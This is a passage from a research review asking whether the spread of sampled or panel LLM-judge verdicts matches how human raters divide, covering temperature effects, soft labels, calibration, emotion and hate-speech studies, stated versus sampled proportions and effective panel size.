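# Does disagreement among sampled AI judgments match disagreement among people?

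## What vote shares measure, and what it means for them to match people

A large language model can do the work of a human rater. It takes a text, an answer to a question or a pair of answers and returns a label, score or preference. Researchers call a model in this role an LLM judge. Developers use judges to grade chatbots, label data and supply the preferences used to train other models.

A single verdict doesn't show how firm it is, and the same judge may return a different one if asked again. Many users therefore collect several verdicts on each item and record the vote share, the fraction of verdicts that choose a given label. If eight of ten verdicts call a comment toxic, the vote share for "toxic" is 0.8. An item's human split is the proportions in which a population of human raters would label it. Nothing in the way a judge produces votes guarantees that the vote share matches the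 human split, so it may be wrong to read 0.8 as a degree of certainty and then as a forecast that about eight in ten people would call the comment toxic. Whether the two can match depends on what made the verdicts differ.

### Where the spread comes from

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, and a sampling procedure picks one according to a setting called temperature. At temperature 1 the procedure draws tokens at their computed probabilities, lower settings favour the likelier tokens, and at temperature 0 it always takes the likeliest. For a choice between two labels, temperature T raises the odds to the power 1/T. If a judge model computes a probability of 0.8 for "toxic", the odds are 4 to 1, and at temperature 0.7 it will answer "toxic" about 88 percent of the time. The vote share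 from repeated runs therefore depends partly on a setting that the experimenter chooses and that has no equivalent in human populations.

When a model judges the same item repeatedly under the same instructions, only the random sampling of its output varies. Any bias from training stays the same across runs. Sampling can still change the verdict fairly often. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) cites earlier retest studies in which judges repeated their verdict more than 95 percent of the time at temperature 0 and as little as 70 percent of the time at temperature 1.

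Verdicts still vary somewhat at temperature 0. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) found that lowering the temperature from 1 to 0 cut the rate of flipped verdicts from 13.3 to 2.8 percent for GPT-4o-mini, but only from 13.9 to 7.9 percent for GPT-4.1-mini. The likely cause is rounding in the arithmetic and the way servers group requests into batches. In *Behind Aggregate Scores*, Yorke (2026) had GPT-4.1 compare the same two answers to each of 500 prompts twice at temperature 0. The overall score moved by about one point between runs, but the win, tie or loss outcome changed on 21.2 percent of the prompts.

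*Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) measured four judges at temperature 0 and found verdict variance from 0.13 percent for Claude Haiku to between 5 and 10 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.5, with about 40 percent on close calls. The close-call figure mildly supports the idea that spread tracks disagreement among people, since verdicts vary most when the judge rates two answers nearly equal. The fortyfold range between models is less encouraging. People's disagreement over an item is the same whichever model judges it, so a difference that large mostly reflects the models.

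Researchers can also skip sampling and read the probabilities the judge assigns to the answer tokens. In *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025) compared the judge's most likely verdict with the probability-weighted mean of its possible verdicts. The mean was more accurate in 92 of 120 cases, so the probabilities of the less likely verdicts also carry information. For a judge that answers without reasoning first, drawing many samples at temperature 1 only estimates these probabilities.

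When a judge reasons in writing first, however, its final probabilities depend on the particular chain of reasoning it wrote, and they tend to concentrate on one verdict. When GPT-4o scored single answers from RewardBench, a benchmark of answer pairs with a known preference, the standard deviation of its verdicts (on a scale from 0 to 1) was 0.103 without written reasoning and 0.039 with it. When it chose between two answers, the standard deviation fell from 0.065 to 0.002 with reasoning. Repeated runs can restore some of the lost spread, because each run produces a new chain of reasoning.

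A panel puts the item to several different models. *Replacing Judges with Juries* (Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues, 2024) proposed panels of smaller models from separate families to address the bias and cost of one large judge. Over six datasets, their panel outperformed the large judge at less than a seventh of the price. A panel varies the weights, training data and developer, but holds fixed the prompt and anything the models have in common, such as overlapping training text. It is the closest analogue in form to a human split, because different judges cast one vote each. But the analogy requires the judges to be independent, and *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that nine models carried roughly as much information as two independent votes.

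### Why people divide

Human raters differ for reasons that have little to do with sampling. *Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026), a survey of more than 120 works, groups these reasons by whether they come from the data, the task or the raters. Some of the variation is inconsistency. In one study the survey cites, raters contradicted their own earlier answers about 25 percent of the time across four tasks. Carelessness explains part of this, and indecision presumably explains some of the rest.

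Ambiguity is easiest to see in natural language inference, a standard task in which raters read a premise and decide whether a second sentence follows from it, contradicts it or does neither. *Investigating Reasons for Disagreement in Natural Language Inference* (Jiang and de Marneffe, 2022) lists ten causes of disagreement on such items. In one item, a speaker complains that a venue, apparently a stadium, is too small because it squeezed in only about forty thousand people. Raters had to decide whether it follows that the place "doesn't hold many people". Three answered that it follows and two that it contradicts the premise, because they disagreed about what counts as "many".

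Other splits come from gaps in the guidelines. In some items, raters must judge whether one question follows from another, but questions are neither true nor false, and the guidelines do not cover this case. On one of these items, 45 of 100 raters chose "follows" and 52 chose "neither".

Some disagreement comes from the raters' own tastes and values. Two people may understand a joke the same way but disagree about whether it is funny. They may also agree on what a remark means and how it will hurt, but weigh that hurt against free expression differently. This second kind of disagreement is a value conflict, which clearer wording will not settle. Xu and Jurgens report evidence that moral values influence judgments of offensiveness more strongly than geography or cultural background does. For less charged tasks, such as natural language inference, demographic traits do not consistently explain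 who gives which label.

A 60 to 40 split looks the same whichever of these causes produced it, but the cause matters a great deal for an AI judge. The judge receives the same text and instructions as the raters, so its votes can partly reflect ambiguity. It has no direct information about how tired the raters were or what they care about, and can reflect those only as far as its training happened to encode them. A human split also depends on which population the raters come from. Xu and Jurgens mention that members of a community label gang-related language differently from academic annotators, so a judge could match one group and miss the other.

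### From gold labels to soft labels

For decades, researchers usually treated disagreement among raters as error. An influential 1979 method by Dawid and Skene assumes that each item has one hidden true label, estimates how reliable each rater is, and infers the true label from the votes. Simpler projects take the majority vote. Both approaches produce a hard label, which is one label per item. A soft label instead keeps the proportions, so a three-to-two vote becomes 0.6 and 0.4.

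Pavlick and Kwiatkowski (2019), in *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences*, tested the assumption of a single truth. They had 50 people rate each of about 500 sentence pairs on a sliding scale from "definitely not true" to "definitely true". If disagreement were only noise, the ratings of a pair should form one hump around the true value. For each pair, they fitted a single bell curve and a mixture of several, then checked which better predicted ten ratings they had held back. Most pairs showed a single hump, but in 20 percent of pairs the mixture predicted the held-back ratings better than the single curve, and a second group of raters carried more than a fifth of its weight. Disagreement also grew with context in a smaller follow-up, where the variance of the ratings rose from 0.34 when raters saw single words to 0.56 when they saw a full paragraph. Longer texts tire people,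 which could explain some of the rise, and Pavlick and Kwiatkowski call the follow-up exploratory.

They also checked whether the output probabilities of BERT, an early language model, already matched the human ratings, but the two differed even on pairs where BERT predicted the majority label correctly.

*What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference Data?* (Nie, Zhou and Bansal, 2020) then introduced ChaosNLI, the dataset on which much of the later work relies. It holds 464,500 labels, 100 for each of 4,645 items. Of these, 1,514 come from SNLI, a collection based on image captions, 1,599 from MNLI, which covers more varied genres, and 1,532 from αNLI, where raters choose the likelier of two explanations for a short story. To weed out careless raters, Nie and colleagues mixed in items on which more than 95 percent of an earlier group had agreed, and blocked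 anyone whose accuracy on those items fell below 75 percent. They could not use agreement on the other items because disagreement was what they wanted to measure.

Nie and colleagues built the SNLI and MNLI parts of ChaosNLI only from items on which exactly three of the five original raters had agreed, so these parts contain far more disagreement than ordinary data. The disagreements are about what sentences mean, so a judge's success on ChaosNLI is some evidence that it can match how people divide over ambiguous sentences, but very little evidence that it can match how they divide over values.

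Uma, Fornaciari and colleagues (2021), in *Learning from Disagreement*, compared ways of training on divided labels across six datasets. Where each item had many labels from good raters, training directly on soft labels beat training on a single correct label. With fewer or poorer labels, a mixture of hard and soft labels usually gave the best accuracy. The ranking of the methods also depended heavily on the evaluation measure. Plank (2022), in *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, gave the field its current vocabulary. She prefers "variation" to "disagreement", because "disagreement" implies that only one view can be right, and she reserves "error" for slips of attention. She observed that most papers proposing new methods for divided labels still scored them against hard labels. The habit has lasted, and *Distributions In, Distributions Out* (2025) still had to argue against treating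 a spread of labels as a noisy measurement of one truth.

### Three tests of a match

"The judge agrees with people" can mean at least three things, and a judge may agree in one sense but not another. For items with two labels, let p be the share of people who choose the positive label and q the judge's vote share for it.

The most common test is whether the judge picks the majority label, that is, whether p and q fall on the same side of one half. Accuracy and similar scores measure this, but not the size of the majority.

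A different test is whether the judge spreads its votes most on the items that divide people most. One measure of division is entropy, H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ, summed over the labels. It is zero when everyone agrees and highest when the votes divide equally. Another is the vote variance, p(1−p), which runs from 0 for unanimity to 0.25 for an even split. *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (Ni, Fan and colleagues, 2025) uses the variance correlation, which is the Pearson correlation across items between p(1−p) and q(1−q). Uma and colleagues correlate entropies instead.

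The strictest test compares the proportions themselves. With two labels, the distance is |p−q|, averaged over the items. With more labels, a common measure is the total variation distance, ½ Σ |pᵢ−qᵢ|, and another is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, ½ KL(p‖m) + ½ KL(q‖m), where m is the average of the two distributions and KL(p‖m) = Σ pᵢ log(pᵢ/mᵢ). Each is zero only when the two distributions are identical.

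The table shows how much the tests' results can differ on just two items. The first two rows are examples from Ni and colleagues, and the other two extend them.

| Human shares p | Judge's shares q | Majority label | Order of disagreement | Mean distance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.33, 0.40 | 0.40, 0.33 | right on both | reversed | 0.07 |
| 0.33, 0.40 | 0.15, 0.40 | right on both | right | 0.09 |
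| 0.20, 0.40 | 0.80, 0.60 | wrong on both | right | 0.40 |
| 0.33, 0.40 | 0, 0 | right on both | none, as there is no spread | 0.365 |

The third judge's votes have exactly the same variance as the human votes on each item, but express the opposite opinion. The fourth judge has perfect accuracy even though its votes never show any disagreement.

Which test matters depends on how the vote shares are used. Sending doubtful cases to a human reviewer only requires ranking them correctly. The vote shares need to match the proportions among people if they replace a survey of raters or become a training target for a reward model, which is a model whose scores another model learns to raise.

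### Why calibration to the majority fails

In machine learning, the standard way to check a model's stated confidence is to measure its calibration. A model is calibrated if 70 percent of the predictions it makes with 70 percent confidence are correct. The usual measure, expected calibration error, sorts predictions into bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by the number of predictions in it. "Correct" normally means agreement with the human majority.

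Baan, Aziz and colleagues (2022), in *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree*, showed that measuring calibration against the majority label fails on items that divide people. On an item that divides people 60 to 40, an oracle that reports the human split exactly gives 0.6 to the majority label. Because that label counts as correct by definition, the oracle is always right, so it is rated underconfident, with an error of 0.4. It could avoid that error only by misreporting the split. On the SNLI part of ChaosNLI, the oracle had a calibration error of 0.25, worse than the 0.14 of RoBERTa, an ordinary trained classifier.

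Temperature scaling, the standard fix for poor calibration, misleads in the same way. It flattens or sharpens all of a model's probabilities by the same factor. When Baan and colleagues applied it to RoBERTa, the model's calibration error fell from 0.14 to 0.03. But its average distance from the human split fell only slightly, from 0.26 to 0.22, and fewer items than before matched that split almost perfectly.

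This objection to majority labels does not apply where a right answer exists. If a few raters get the capital of Italy wrong, an AI judge should not reproduce their share of the votes. Majority labels become a problem when a benchmark mixes such items with disputed ones and scores them all the same way.

A better target is calibration to raters, which means that among items where the judge's vote share is 70 percent, about 70 percent of human votes should agree. This is still weaker than matching the human split on each item. Suppose a judge gives 70 percent to two items, one with a human split of 50 percent and the other with 90 percent. It is perfectly calibrated on average, but it gives the same score to an open dispute and a near consensus. Baan and colleagues therefore compare the distributions item by item. Such a comparison can also separate the judge's uncertainty about the human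 split from the rater disagreement that would remain if the split were known exactly.

### Too few votes, too few raters

Both sides of the comparison are usually small samples, and small samples mislead in different ways on each side.

Suppose people divide 60 to 40 on an item and the judge picks the majority label with probability 0.95. Ten runs will all give that label with probability 0.95¹⁰, or about 60 percent, so the judge will usually show no disagreement on an item that splits people almost evenly. More runs would reveal an occasional dissenting vote, but the vote share would settle near 0.95 rather than 0.6, because extra runs only give a more precise estimate of the judge's own probability.

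More raters bring the estimate closer to the human split, but most datasets have few. Khurana, Nalisnick and colleagues (2024), in *Crowd-Calibrator*, put the usual number at three to five per item. If four raters are drawn from the same 60 to 40 population, they will be unanimous with probability 0.6⁴ + 0.4⁴, or about 15.5 percent, so roughly one such item in six or seven will show no disagreement. With five raters, most will hold the population's minority view about 32 percent of the time. The number of raters also limits which splits are possible. As *SemEval-2023 Task 11* (2023), a shared competition on learning from disagreement, notes, an odd number of raters can never produce an even split.

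ChaosNLI shows that five votes can misrepresent how a larger group would judge an item. When Nie and colleagues raised the number of raters from five to 100, the majority label changed on 25 percent of the SNLI items and 32 percent of the MNLI items. All the items had been chosen because their original majorities were narrow. One SNLI item describes a woman on a bench wearing headphones and asks whether she is listening to music. Three of the first five raters answered that this follows, but 93 of the next 100 chose "neither".

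For a single item, *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (Li, Yu and Li, 2026) gives the expected squared distance between the true split and an estimate from m independent raters as (1 − Σ pᵢ²)/m, where pᵢ is the true share choosing option i. For a 60–40 split, that is 0.48/m. The typical sampling error in the share itself is then about 0.24 with four raters and 0.05 with a hundred. Small pools also understate division on average. If p is the true share choosing one of two options, the vote variance computed from m raters has an expected value of p(1−p)(1−1/m), which for four raters is three quarters of the true variance. Multiplying by m/(m−1) corrects the average but doesn't make the estimate for any single item more reliable.

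A low correlation between judge and raters is therefore ambiguous. It can mean that the judge splits its votes on different items than people do, or that four raters are too few to show which items people disagree on. Baan and colleagues addressed this by measuring how well people would score. For each item they drew 20 of the 100 human votes, treated them as a classifier's output, and measured the errors against all 100. Two such human samples had almost identical patterns of error, with a divergence of 0.004. The divergence between RoBERTa's pattern and the human one was 0.688, or 0.611 after temperature scaling, which is far too large to be explained by a shortage of raters.

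## Emotion and hate-speech labels: sampling one model repeatedly, or asking it how people would divide

Lee, An and Thorne (2023), in *Can Large Language Models Capture Dissenting Human Voices?*, tested whether large language models match the human votes in ChaosNLI better than RoBERTa, a small classifier. They estimated each model's label distribution either by sampling many answers and counting the labels, or by reading the probabilities of the answer tokens. Neither estimate matched the human votes well. GPT-3, by far the largest model they tested, was further from the human split than RoBERTa on every part of the dataset. Its entropy was below 0.1 on most items, while human entropy on the SNLI and MNLI items was mostly between 0.8 and 1. They also sorted items by Jiang and de Marneffe's ten causes of disagreement and saw no link between model entropy and human entropy for any cause.

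They also found that a test made up only of disputed items can rank the wrong model first. On the 100 items that divided people most, Stable Vicuna matched the human split most closely, even though it was the least accurate model on ChaosNLI as a whole. It was uncertain about nearly everything, so it scored well wherever people disagreed.

### Forty answers per comment

Inoshita, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty*, ran a similar test with newer models on emotions, where people disagree more often. Their main dataset was GoEmotions, a collection of 58,011 Reddit comments. Three to five raters labelled each comment, choosing from 27 emotions and "neutral". The researchers used 2,000 of these comments: 500 on which all raters picked the same emotion, 1,000 with partial agreement, and 500 on which no two raters shared a label.

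Four models labelled each comment ten times at each of four temperatures (0, 0.3, 0.7 and 1), giving 40 answers per comment from each model. Inoshita and colleagues computed the entropy of the human labels and of the model's labels for each comment, then calculated the rank correlation between the two entropies across comments. They also measured the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the human and model label distributions, on a scale from 0 to 1.

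| Model | Entropy correlation, temperature 0 | Temperature 1 | All 40 answers | Divergence, temperature 0 | Temperature 1 | All 40 answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.216 | 0.209 | 0.228 | 0.575 | 0.554 | 0.558 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.146 | 0.207 | 0.204 | 0.624 | 0.576 | 0.587 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.161 | 0.203 | 0.219 | 0.636 | 0.568 | 0.584 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.114 | 0.210 | 0.235 | 0.547 | 0.454 | 0.453 |

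With all 40 answers, the correlations lie between 0.20 and 0.24. They are clearly above zero, but a correlation of 0.22 accounts for only about 5 percent of the variation in rank. A version of RoBERTa fine-tuned on GoEmotions labels reached a correlation of 0.471, with a divergence of 0.299. Small rater pools limit the correlation any model can reach, but RoBERTa was compared with the same human labels, so the size of the pools can't explain why the large models did so much worse.

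RoBERTa's lead may be somewhat exaggerated. Inoshita and colleagues say they drew their comments from the whole corpus, and RoBERTa was trained on part of that corpus, so its training data may have included some of the test comments. The choice of comments probably also raises the correlations for all the models. Comments with full agreement or full disagreement make up about 20 percent of GoEmotions but half of the test set, and correlations tend to be higher when a sample contains more extreme cases.

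### What temperature adds

GPT-5.4-mini's correlation with human disagreement was as high at temperature 0 as at temperature 1, though it should nearly vanish at temperature 0 if the models' spread came only from random sampling. The likely reason is that the prompt told the models to select all the emotions that apply. Ten identical answers that each list anger and annoyance count as an even split between two labels. The entropy therefore reflects both how many emotions a model lists and how much its answers vary, and at temperature 0 nearly all of it must come from the number listed.

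For GPT-5.4-mini, random sampling added no information about where people disagree. It added some for the other three models, whose correlations rose from 0.11–0.16 to about 0.21. Qwen3-8B made almost all of its gain by temperature 0.3.

Higher temperatures did bring every model's distribution closer to the human one, but this doesn't help to identify the comments people dispute. A higher temperature spreads a model's votes on every comment, including those on which people agree. If the model was overconfident, this reduces the average distance.

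Some of the remaining distance comes from ordinary labelling errors. GPT-5.4-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama 3.1 8B chose "disapproval" 16 to 27 percentage points more often than people did. Qwen3-8B had the lowest divergence, but Inoshita and colleagues attribute this to its tendency to choose "neutral", which avoids large errors. All four models were much better at emotions that are explicit in the text. For gratitude, which often comes with the word "thank", the correlation between model and human label rates across comments was 0.63 to 0.76. For realization, which a reader has to infer, it was 0.06 to 0.18.

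The second dataset, EmoBank, contains sentences that people rated from 1 to 5 for pleasantness, excitement and dominance. The models' ratings correlated with human ratings at 0.49 to 0.67 for pleasantness but only 0.19 to 0.34 for the other two scales. These results support the finding about openly expressed emotions, but they compare average ratings, so they don't test whether the spread of the models' ratings follows human disagreement.

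### Correcting the shares afterwards

Inoshita and colleagues tried three ways to correct the models' label shares, each fitted on four fifths of the comments and tested on the rest. Temperature scaling helped only slightly, as it had with RoBERTa on ChaosNLI. Subtracting each model's average bias for each emotion helped the most biased models. Isotonic regression worked best for three of the four models. For each emotion, it learns a curve that converts the model's share into an estimated human share and never falls as the model's share rises. It cut the divergence by about 12 percent for GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 and 14 percent for Llama 3.1 8B, but raised it for Qwen3-8B from 0.453 to 0.471.

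Even after correction, no model scored below 0.449, still far from RoBERTa's 0.299. A correction curve can undo a model's general overuse of "disapproval". But if the model gives that label the same share on two comments, the curve corrects both in the same way, even if people agree about one and divide over the other. Fitting the curves also requires human labels, which reduces the savings from using a model.

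### Asking for the proportion directly

A researcher can sample a model's verdict repeatedly or ask the model once what proportion of people would choose a label. Ni and colleagues compared the two methods on five tasks. Three, from GoEmotions, were to detect positive, negative and ambiguous emotions in comments. The fourth was to detect hate speech in social media posts from the Gab Hate Corpus, and the fifth was to choose between chatbot answers. They kept only items with at least four raters. For each task they built a random set of 1,000 items and a set of 200 disputed items, where the minority had at least two raters and between a third and half of the votes.

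The sampling method drew ten answers at temperature 0.6 or 0.7 and used the vote share. The comparison covered 120 settings, which combined four model sizes, three kinds of reasoning, the five tasks, and prompts with or without worked examples. On the random sets, asking for the proportion gave a higher variance correlation than sampling did in 95 percent of settings and a smaller distance from the human split in 92.5 percent. On the disputed sets, it gave a smaller distance in 98.3 percent. Sampling predicted the majority label better in about 72 percent of settings.

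The gap between stated proportions and sampled votes was often large. For Llama 3.3 70B without reasoning or examples, the variance correlation on hate speech was 0.34 with proportions and 0.07 with votes.

However, the sampling prompt asked the model to predict which label the majority of human annotators would choose, not to give its own opinion. A model that correctly predicted a 60 to 40 split should therefore give the majority label all ten times. Every answer would be correct, but its vote share would be 1, its measured spread zero, and its distance from the human split 0.4.

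Let p be the share of raters who would call a post hateful. Suppose the model's information leaves a bell curve of plausible values for p, centered on 0.6. A model asked for the proportion should give the average, 0.6. A model asked for the majority label, with ideal sampling at temperature 1, would return "hateful" with the probability that p exceeds one half. That probability is about 0.98 if the curve's standard deviation is 0.05, and about 0.69 if it is 0.2. So the vote share, the fraction of samples that say "hateful", comes closer to the human split as the model's estimate of that split gets less precise. The vote share measures judge ignorance, which is the judge's uncertainty about how people would divide.

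Sampled votes can still contain some information about disagreement, because the majority is hardest to predict when people divide almost evenly. But the comparison's design strongly favored stated proportions for measuring disagreement, and sampled votes for predicting the majority label. The result is useful to anyone who samples predictions of the majority, but it doesn't show how well a model's own opinions would match the human split. Inoshita et al. and Lee et al. asked for the model's own reading of each text, and they too found only a weak match or none.

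### Newer models and other kinds of question

In *BehaviorBench*, Huang, Xie and colleagues (2026) provide a comparison without this flaw, using economic games and personality surveys. In the single-round games, they sampled the model by telling it that it was a player and recording its choice many times. They separately asked it how a population of players would choose. They measured the distance between two distributions as how far choices would have to move, on average, to turn one into the other, on a scale from 0 to 100.

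| Model | Distance of sampled choices from people's | Distance of stated distribution from people's |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 5 | 26.7 | 8.9 |
| GPT 5.6 Sol | 24.9 | 6.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 21.3 | 5.4 |
| Centaur-70B | 16.9 | 32.3 |

Resampling the human players gave a distance of 2.0, so even the best stated distribution left some error. Across the benchmark, most general-purpose models did better with stated distributions, but Centaur-70B, a model trained on records of human behaviour, did worse with them.

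Sampling can produce little spread, as in the dictator game, where a player divides 100 dollars with a stranger who has no say. All nine commercial models, from three developers, were exactly the same distance from human choices (25.8), most plausibly because all nine gave the same answer on every run. Economists have published a great deal about such games, though, so the models' estimates of how people play may partly reproduce known results. The models would have less published material to draw on for an unfamiliar Reddit comment.

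Earlier work on opinion data had similar results. In *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models* (2024), Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto had models predict the opinions of demographic groups. The average total variation distance between predicted and actual opinions was 0.204 when GPT-4 stated the distribution and 0.237 when it wrote out a string of sample answers. People who guessed the opinions of others scored 0.250. GPT-4 did better than these people, but people are poor at predicting the views of their political opponents, so this doesn't show that its predictions could replace a survey. *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (2025) adopted stated distributions because of such results, and cites evidence that the probabilities models assign to answers are usually much more concentrated than human opinion.

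A model can also express doubt within a single answer. In *How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?* (2026), models answered questions about court opinions and could choose "uncertain" instead of either reading. They chose it more often on questions where three human annotators were split. Three annotators give only a rough measure of disagreement, but the result fits the other evidence that a model's explicit answers about uncertainty can reflect human disagreement that doesn't show up in its repeated verdicts.

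### Why stated and sampled distributions differ

To reproduce a human split by sampling, a model must represent the split and choose its answers in those proportions. In *Sample What You Say*, Arabi, Smith and Yadav (2026) tested the second step alone by putting the correct distribution in the prompt of a small chat model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. For five of six common families of distribution, the model could state the right family and parameters for at least 90 percent of the targets. Yet when the prompt described a coin that lands heads 0.5 percent of the time, the model assigned heads a probability of 67.8 percent.

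Changing the temperature cannot correct that error, because raising it moves the 67.8 percent towards 50 percent but never below, and lowering it moves the figure towards 100 percent. The best method Arabi and colleagues tried that needs no further training removed only 19 percent of the error. Larger models without further training did no better than the small one.

Training helped more. Arabi and colleagues sampled a group of answers to the same prompt and gave each answer the reward 2(q − f), where q is the target probability of its outcome and f is the share of the other answers with that outcome. The reward is positive for outcomes that come up too rarely and negative for those that come up too often. This lowered the probability of heads to 4.1 percent, a large improvement but still about eight times the target.

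The probabilities of chat models depend partly on post-training, which turns a model trained to continue text into an assistant. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, studied post-training in Olmo 3, a family of open models with published versions from each stage. They drew 16 answers to each prompt across 15 tasks and measured how much the answers differed in meaning. The table gives the change at each stage as a percentage of the original model's diversity.

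| Version of Olmo 3 | Fine-tuning on example answers | Training on preferred answers | Reinforcement learning | Diversity left |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reasoning model | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Chat model | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| Reinforcement learning only | – | – | −7 | 93% |

Fine-tuning the reasoning model on written reasoning from just two other models removed most of its diversity. On PRISM, a set of prompts about contested values, it removed 78 percent. Turning off the written reasoning afterwards did not restore the diversity. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that the mix of training data matters more than the training method.

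A model whose writing has become less varied may still give varied verdicts. On PRISM, the reasoning model's answers had become more alike in meaning but still often contradicted each other, and Karouzos and colleagues could not tell whether this reflected several viewpoints or incoherence. Their results make it likely that post-training reduces the spread of judges' votes, but they did not measure votes. Using larger models probably doesn't solve the problem. *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (2026) compared stories by chat models and by the original models behind them, and found that the larger chat models mostly wrote less varied stories than the smaller ones.

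A judge whose scores barely vary may be repeating the same errors. Tiwari (2026), in *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, had two small models score 300 answers three times each. Llama 3 8B gave the same score all three times to 97.3 percent of the answers, and Qwen2.5 7B to 92.3 percent. The nine human raters also agreed almost perfectly with one another, so the models were right to show little disagreement. But the models' scores correlated with average human scores at only 0.275 and 0.340.

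### Does reasoning help?

Ni and colleagues also tested whether reasoning improves predictions of human disagreement, using only stated proportions. They compared models they describe as trained by reinforcement on checkable answers with ordinary chat models, which they tested both with and without a request to reason step by step. That kind of training rewards a model when a program confirms its final answer to a problem, such as one in mathematics or code.

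Step-by-step prompting brought the chat models closer to the human split in 72 percent of comparisons on the random sets and 70 percent on the disputed sets. On the disputed sets, where people disagreed strongly, the reasoning models came closer to the human split than the chat models in only 18 percent of comparisons. On the random sets, they had a smaller distance from the human split in 62 percent of comparisons but a higher variance correlation in only 40 percent. Forcing the reasoning models to reason for longer rarely made a significant difference.

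To find out why, Ni and colleagues read 40 items on which DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, and DeepSeek-V3, its chat counterpart, gave very different predictions. In 85 percent of cases, R1 focused on the labelling guidelines and assumed that everyone would apply them the same way. V3 was more likely to consider how people with different backgrounds might react. One post claimed that technology companies were meeting in secret to steal the 2018 election and that the left was desperate to win. R1 didn't treat the left as a protected group, while V3 reasoned that people who identify with the left might find the language offensive. Ni and colleagues suggest that training on problems with one right answer leads models to focus on the least controversial parts of a prompt.

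Chat and reasoning models both gave higher hate-speech scores to posts with exclamation marks or words in capitals, so the chat models' predictions were not necessarily based on a closer reading of the posts. No rater had called one two-word slogan in capitals hateful, but a reasoning model predicted that 30 percent would, and its chat counterpart predicted 60 percent.

Cautious predictions also have an advantage on the disputed sets, as Stable Vicuna did on the hardest ChaosNLI items. Every human share in these sets lies between one third and two thirds, so always predicting one half would never be off by more than 0.17. Almost every model setting had a larger average error than that. In 87.5 percent of the cases that Ni and colleagues analysed, V3's prediction was closer to an even split than R1's, and they note that this helps explain why chat models do better on the disputed sets. The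 result shows that reasoning models predict consensus too often, but not that they are worse at telling disputed posts from clear ones.

It is also unclear whether reinforcement learning is the cause. Only one of the five reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1, had that training directly. The other four were existing models that DeepSeek had fine-tuned on R1's written reasoning. Karouzos and colleagues found that such fine-tuning removed most of Olmo 3's diversity, while reinforcement learning alone removed little. The damage may therefore come from imitating another model's reasoning, although Ni and colleagues measured stated predictions and Karouzos and colleagues measured variety in writing. Xu and Jurgens describe the wider evidence on reasoning and disagreement as mixed.

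### Model size, examples and human labels

Larger models were better overall, but size helped more with majority labels than with disagreement. Ni and colleagues correlated performance with the logarithm of model size in 30 settings, using models from 8 to 671 billion parameters. Larger models tended to predict the majority label better in 87 percent of settings, variance in 73 percent, and the split on disputed items in 57 percent. For negative emotions, larger models were often worse at predicting variance. Without reasoning or examples, the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-V3 had a variance correlation of 0.21, compared with 0.44 for a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model.

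Adding five examples with their human percentages to the prompt improved the variance correlation in 80 percent of comparisons on hate speech but only 13 percent on ambiguous emotions, and slightly hurt performance overall. Five examples may be too few to show how raters divide, and they can push the model towards those particular percentages.

Ni and colleagues got better results by fine-tuning two small models, ModernBERT and DeBERTa-V3, on thousands of examples to predict the share of raters who chose the positive label. They used 2,000 training items for each hate-speech or emotion task and 1,250 for the chatbot task, all with at least four raters. The table compares DeBERTa-V3's variance correlation with the best from the 30 combinations of large model and prompt in which the model output a proportion.

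| Task | Best large model | Fine-tuned DeBERTa-V3 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hate speech | 0.461 | 0.554 |
| Positive emotion | 0.274 | 0.336 |
| Negative emotion | 0.444 | 0.530 |
| Ambiguous emotion | 0.183 | 0.289 |
| Choice between chatbot answers | 0.230 | 0.020 |

The comparison favors the large models, since a user without human labels could not know which of the 30 combinations would do best. DeBERTa-V3 still did better on all four tasks about emotions and hate speech. Ni and colleagues kept training and test data apart, so this lead can't come from having seen the test items, as Inoshita and colleagues' RoBERTa result could.

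Fine-tuning also failed in some cases. On the disputed hate-speech posts, DeBERTa-V3's average distance from the human split was 0.256, compared with 0.170 for the best large model. On chatbot answers, DeBERTa-V3 learned almost nothing from 1,250 training items about which pairs would divide raters.

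## Nine models on sentence pairs: how many independent votes a panel contains

A panel of different models can avoid the biases of a single judge only if the models make different mistakes. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Guneet Kohli tested whether they do, using nine models from seven developers: GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, two Llama 4 models, Qwen3-32B, Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek-V3.

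The models labelled 1,000 items from each of the three parts of ChaosNLI. Kohli drew equal numbers of items with low, medium and high human entropy. Each model voted once per item at temperature 0, so nearly all the spread came from differences between the models. A vote counted as an error if it differed from the majority label from the item's 100 human raters.

### Counting independent votes

Suppose the errors of k judges all have variance σ², and every pair of judges has error correlation φ. The variance of their average error is then σ²(1 + (k−1)φ)/k. For n independent judges it would be σ²/n. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of votes:

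n = k / (1 + (k−1)φ)

The formula comes from Leslie Kish's work on surveys. People from the same neighbourhood tend to answer alike, so they add less information than the same number of people from different neighbourhoods.

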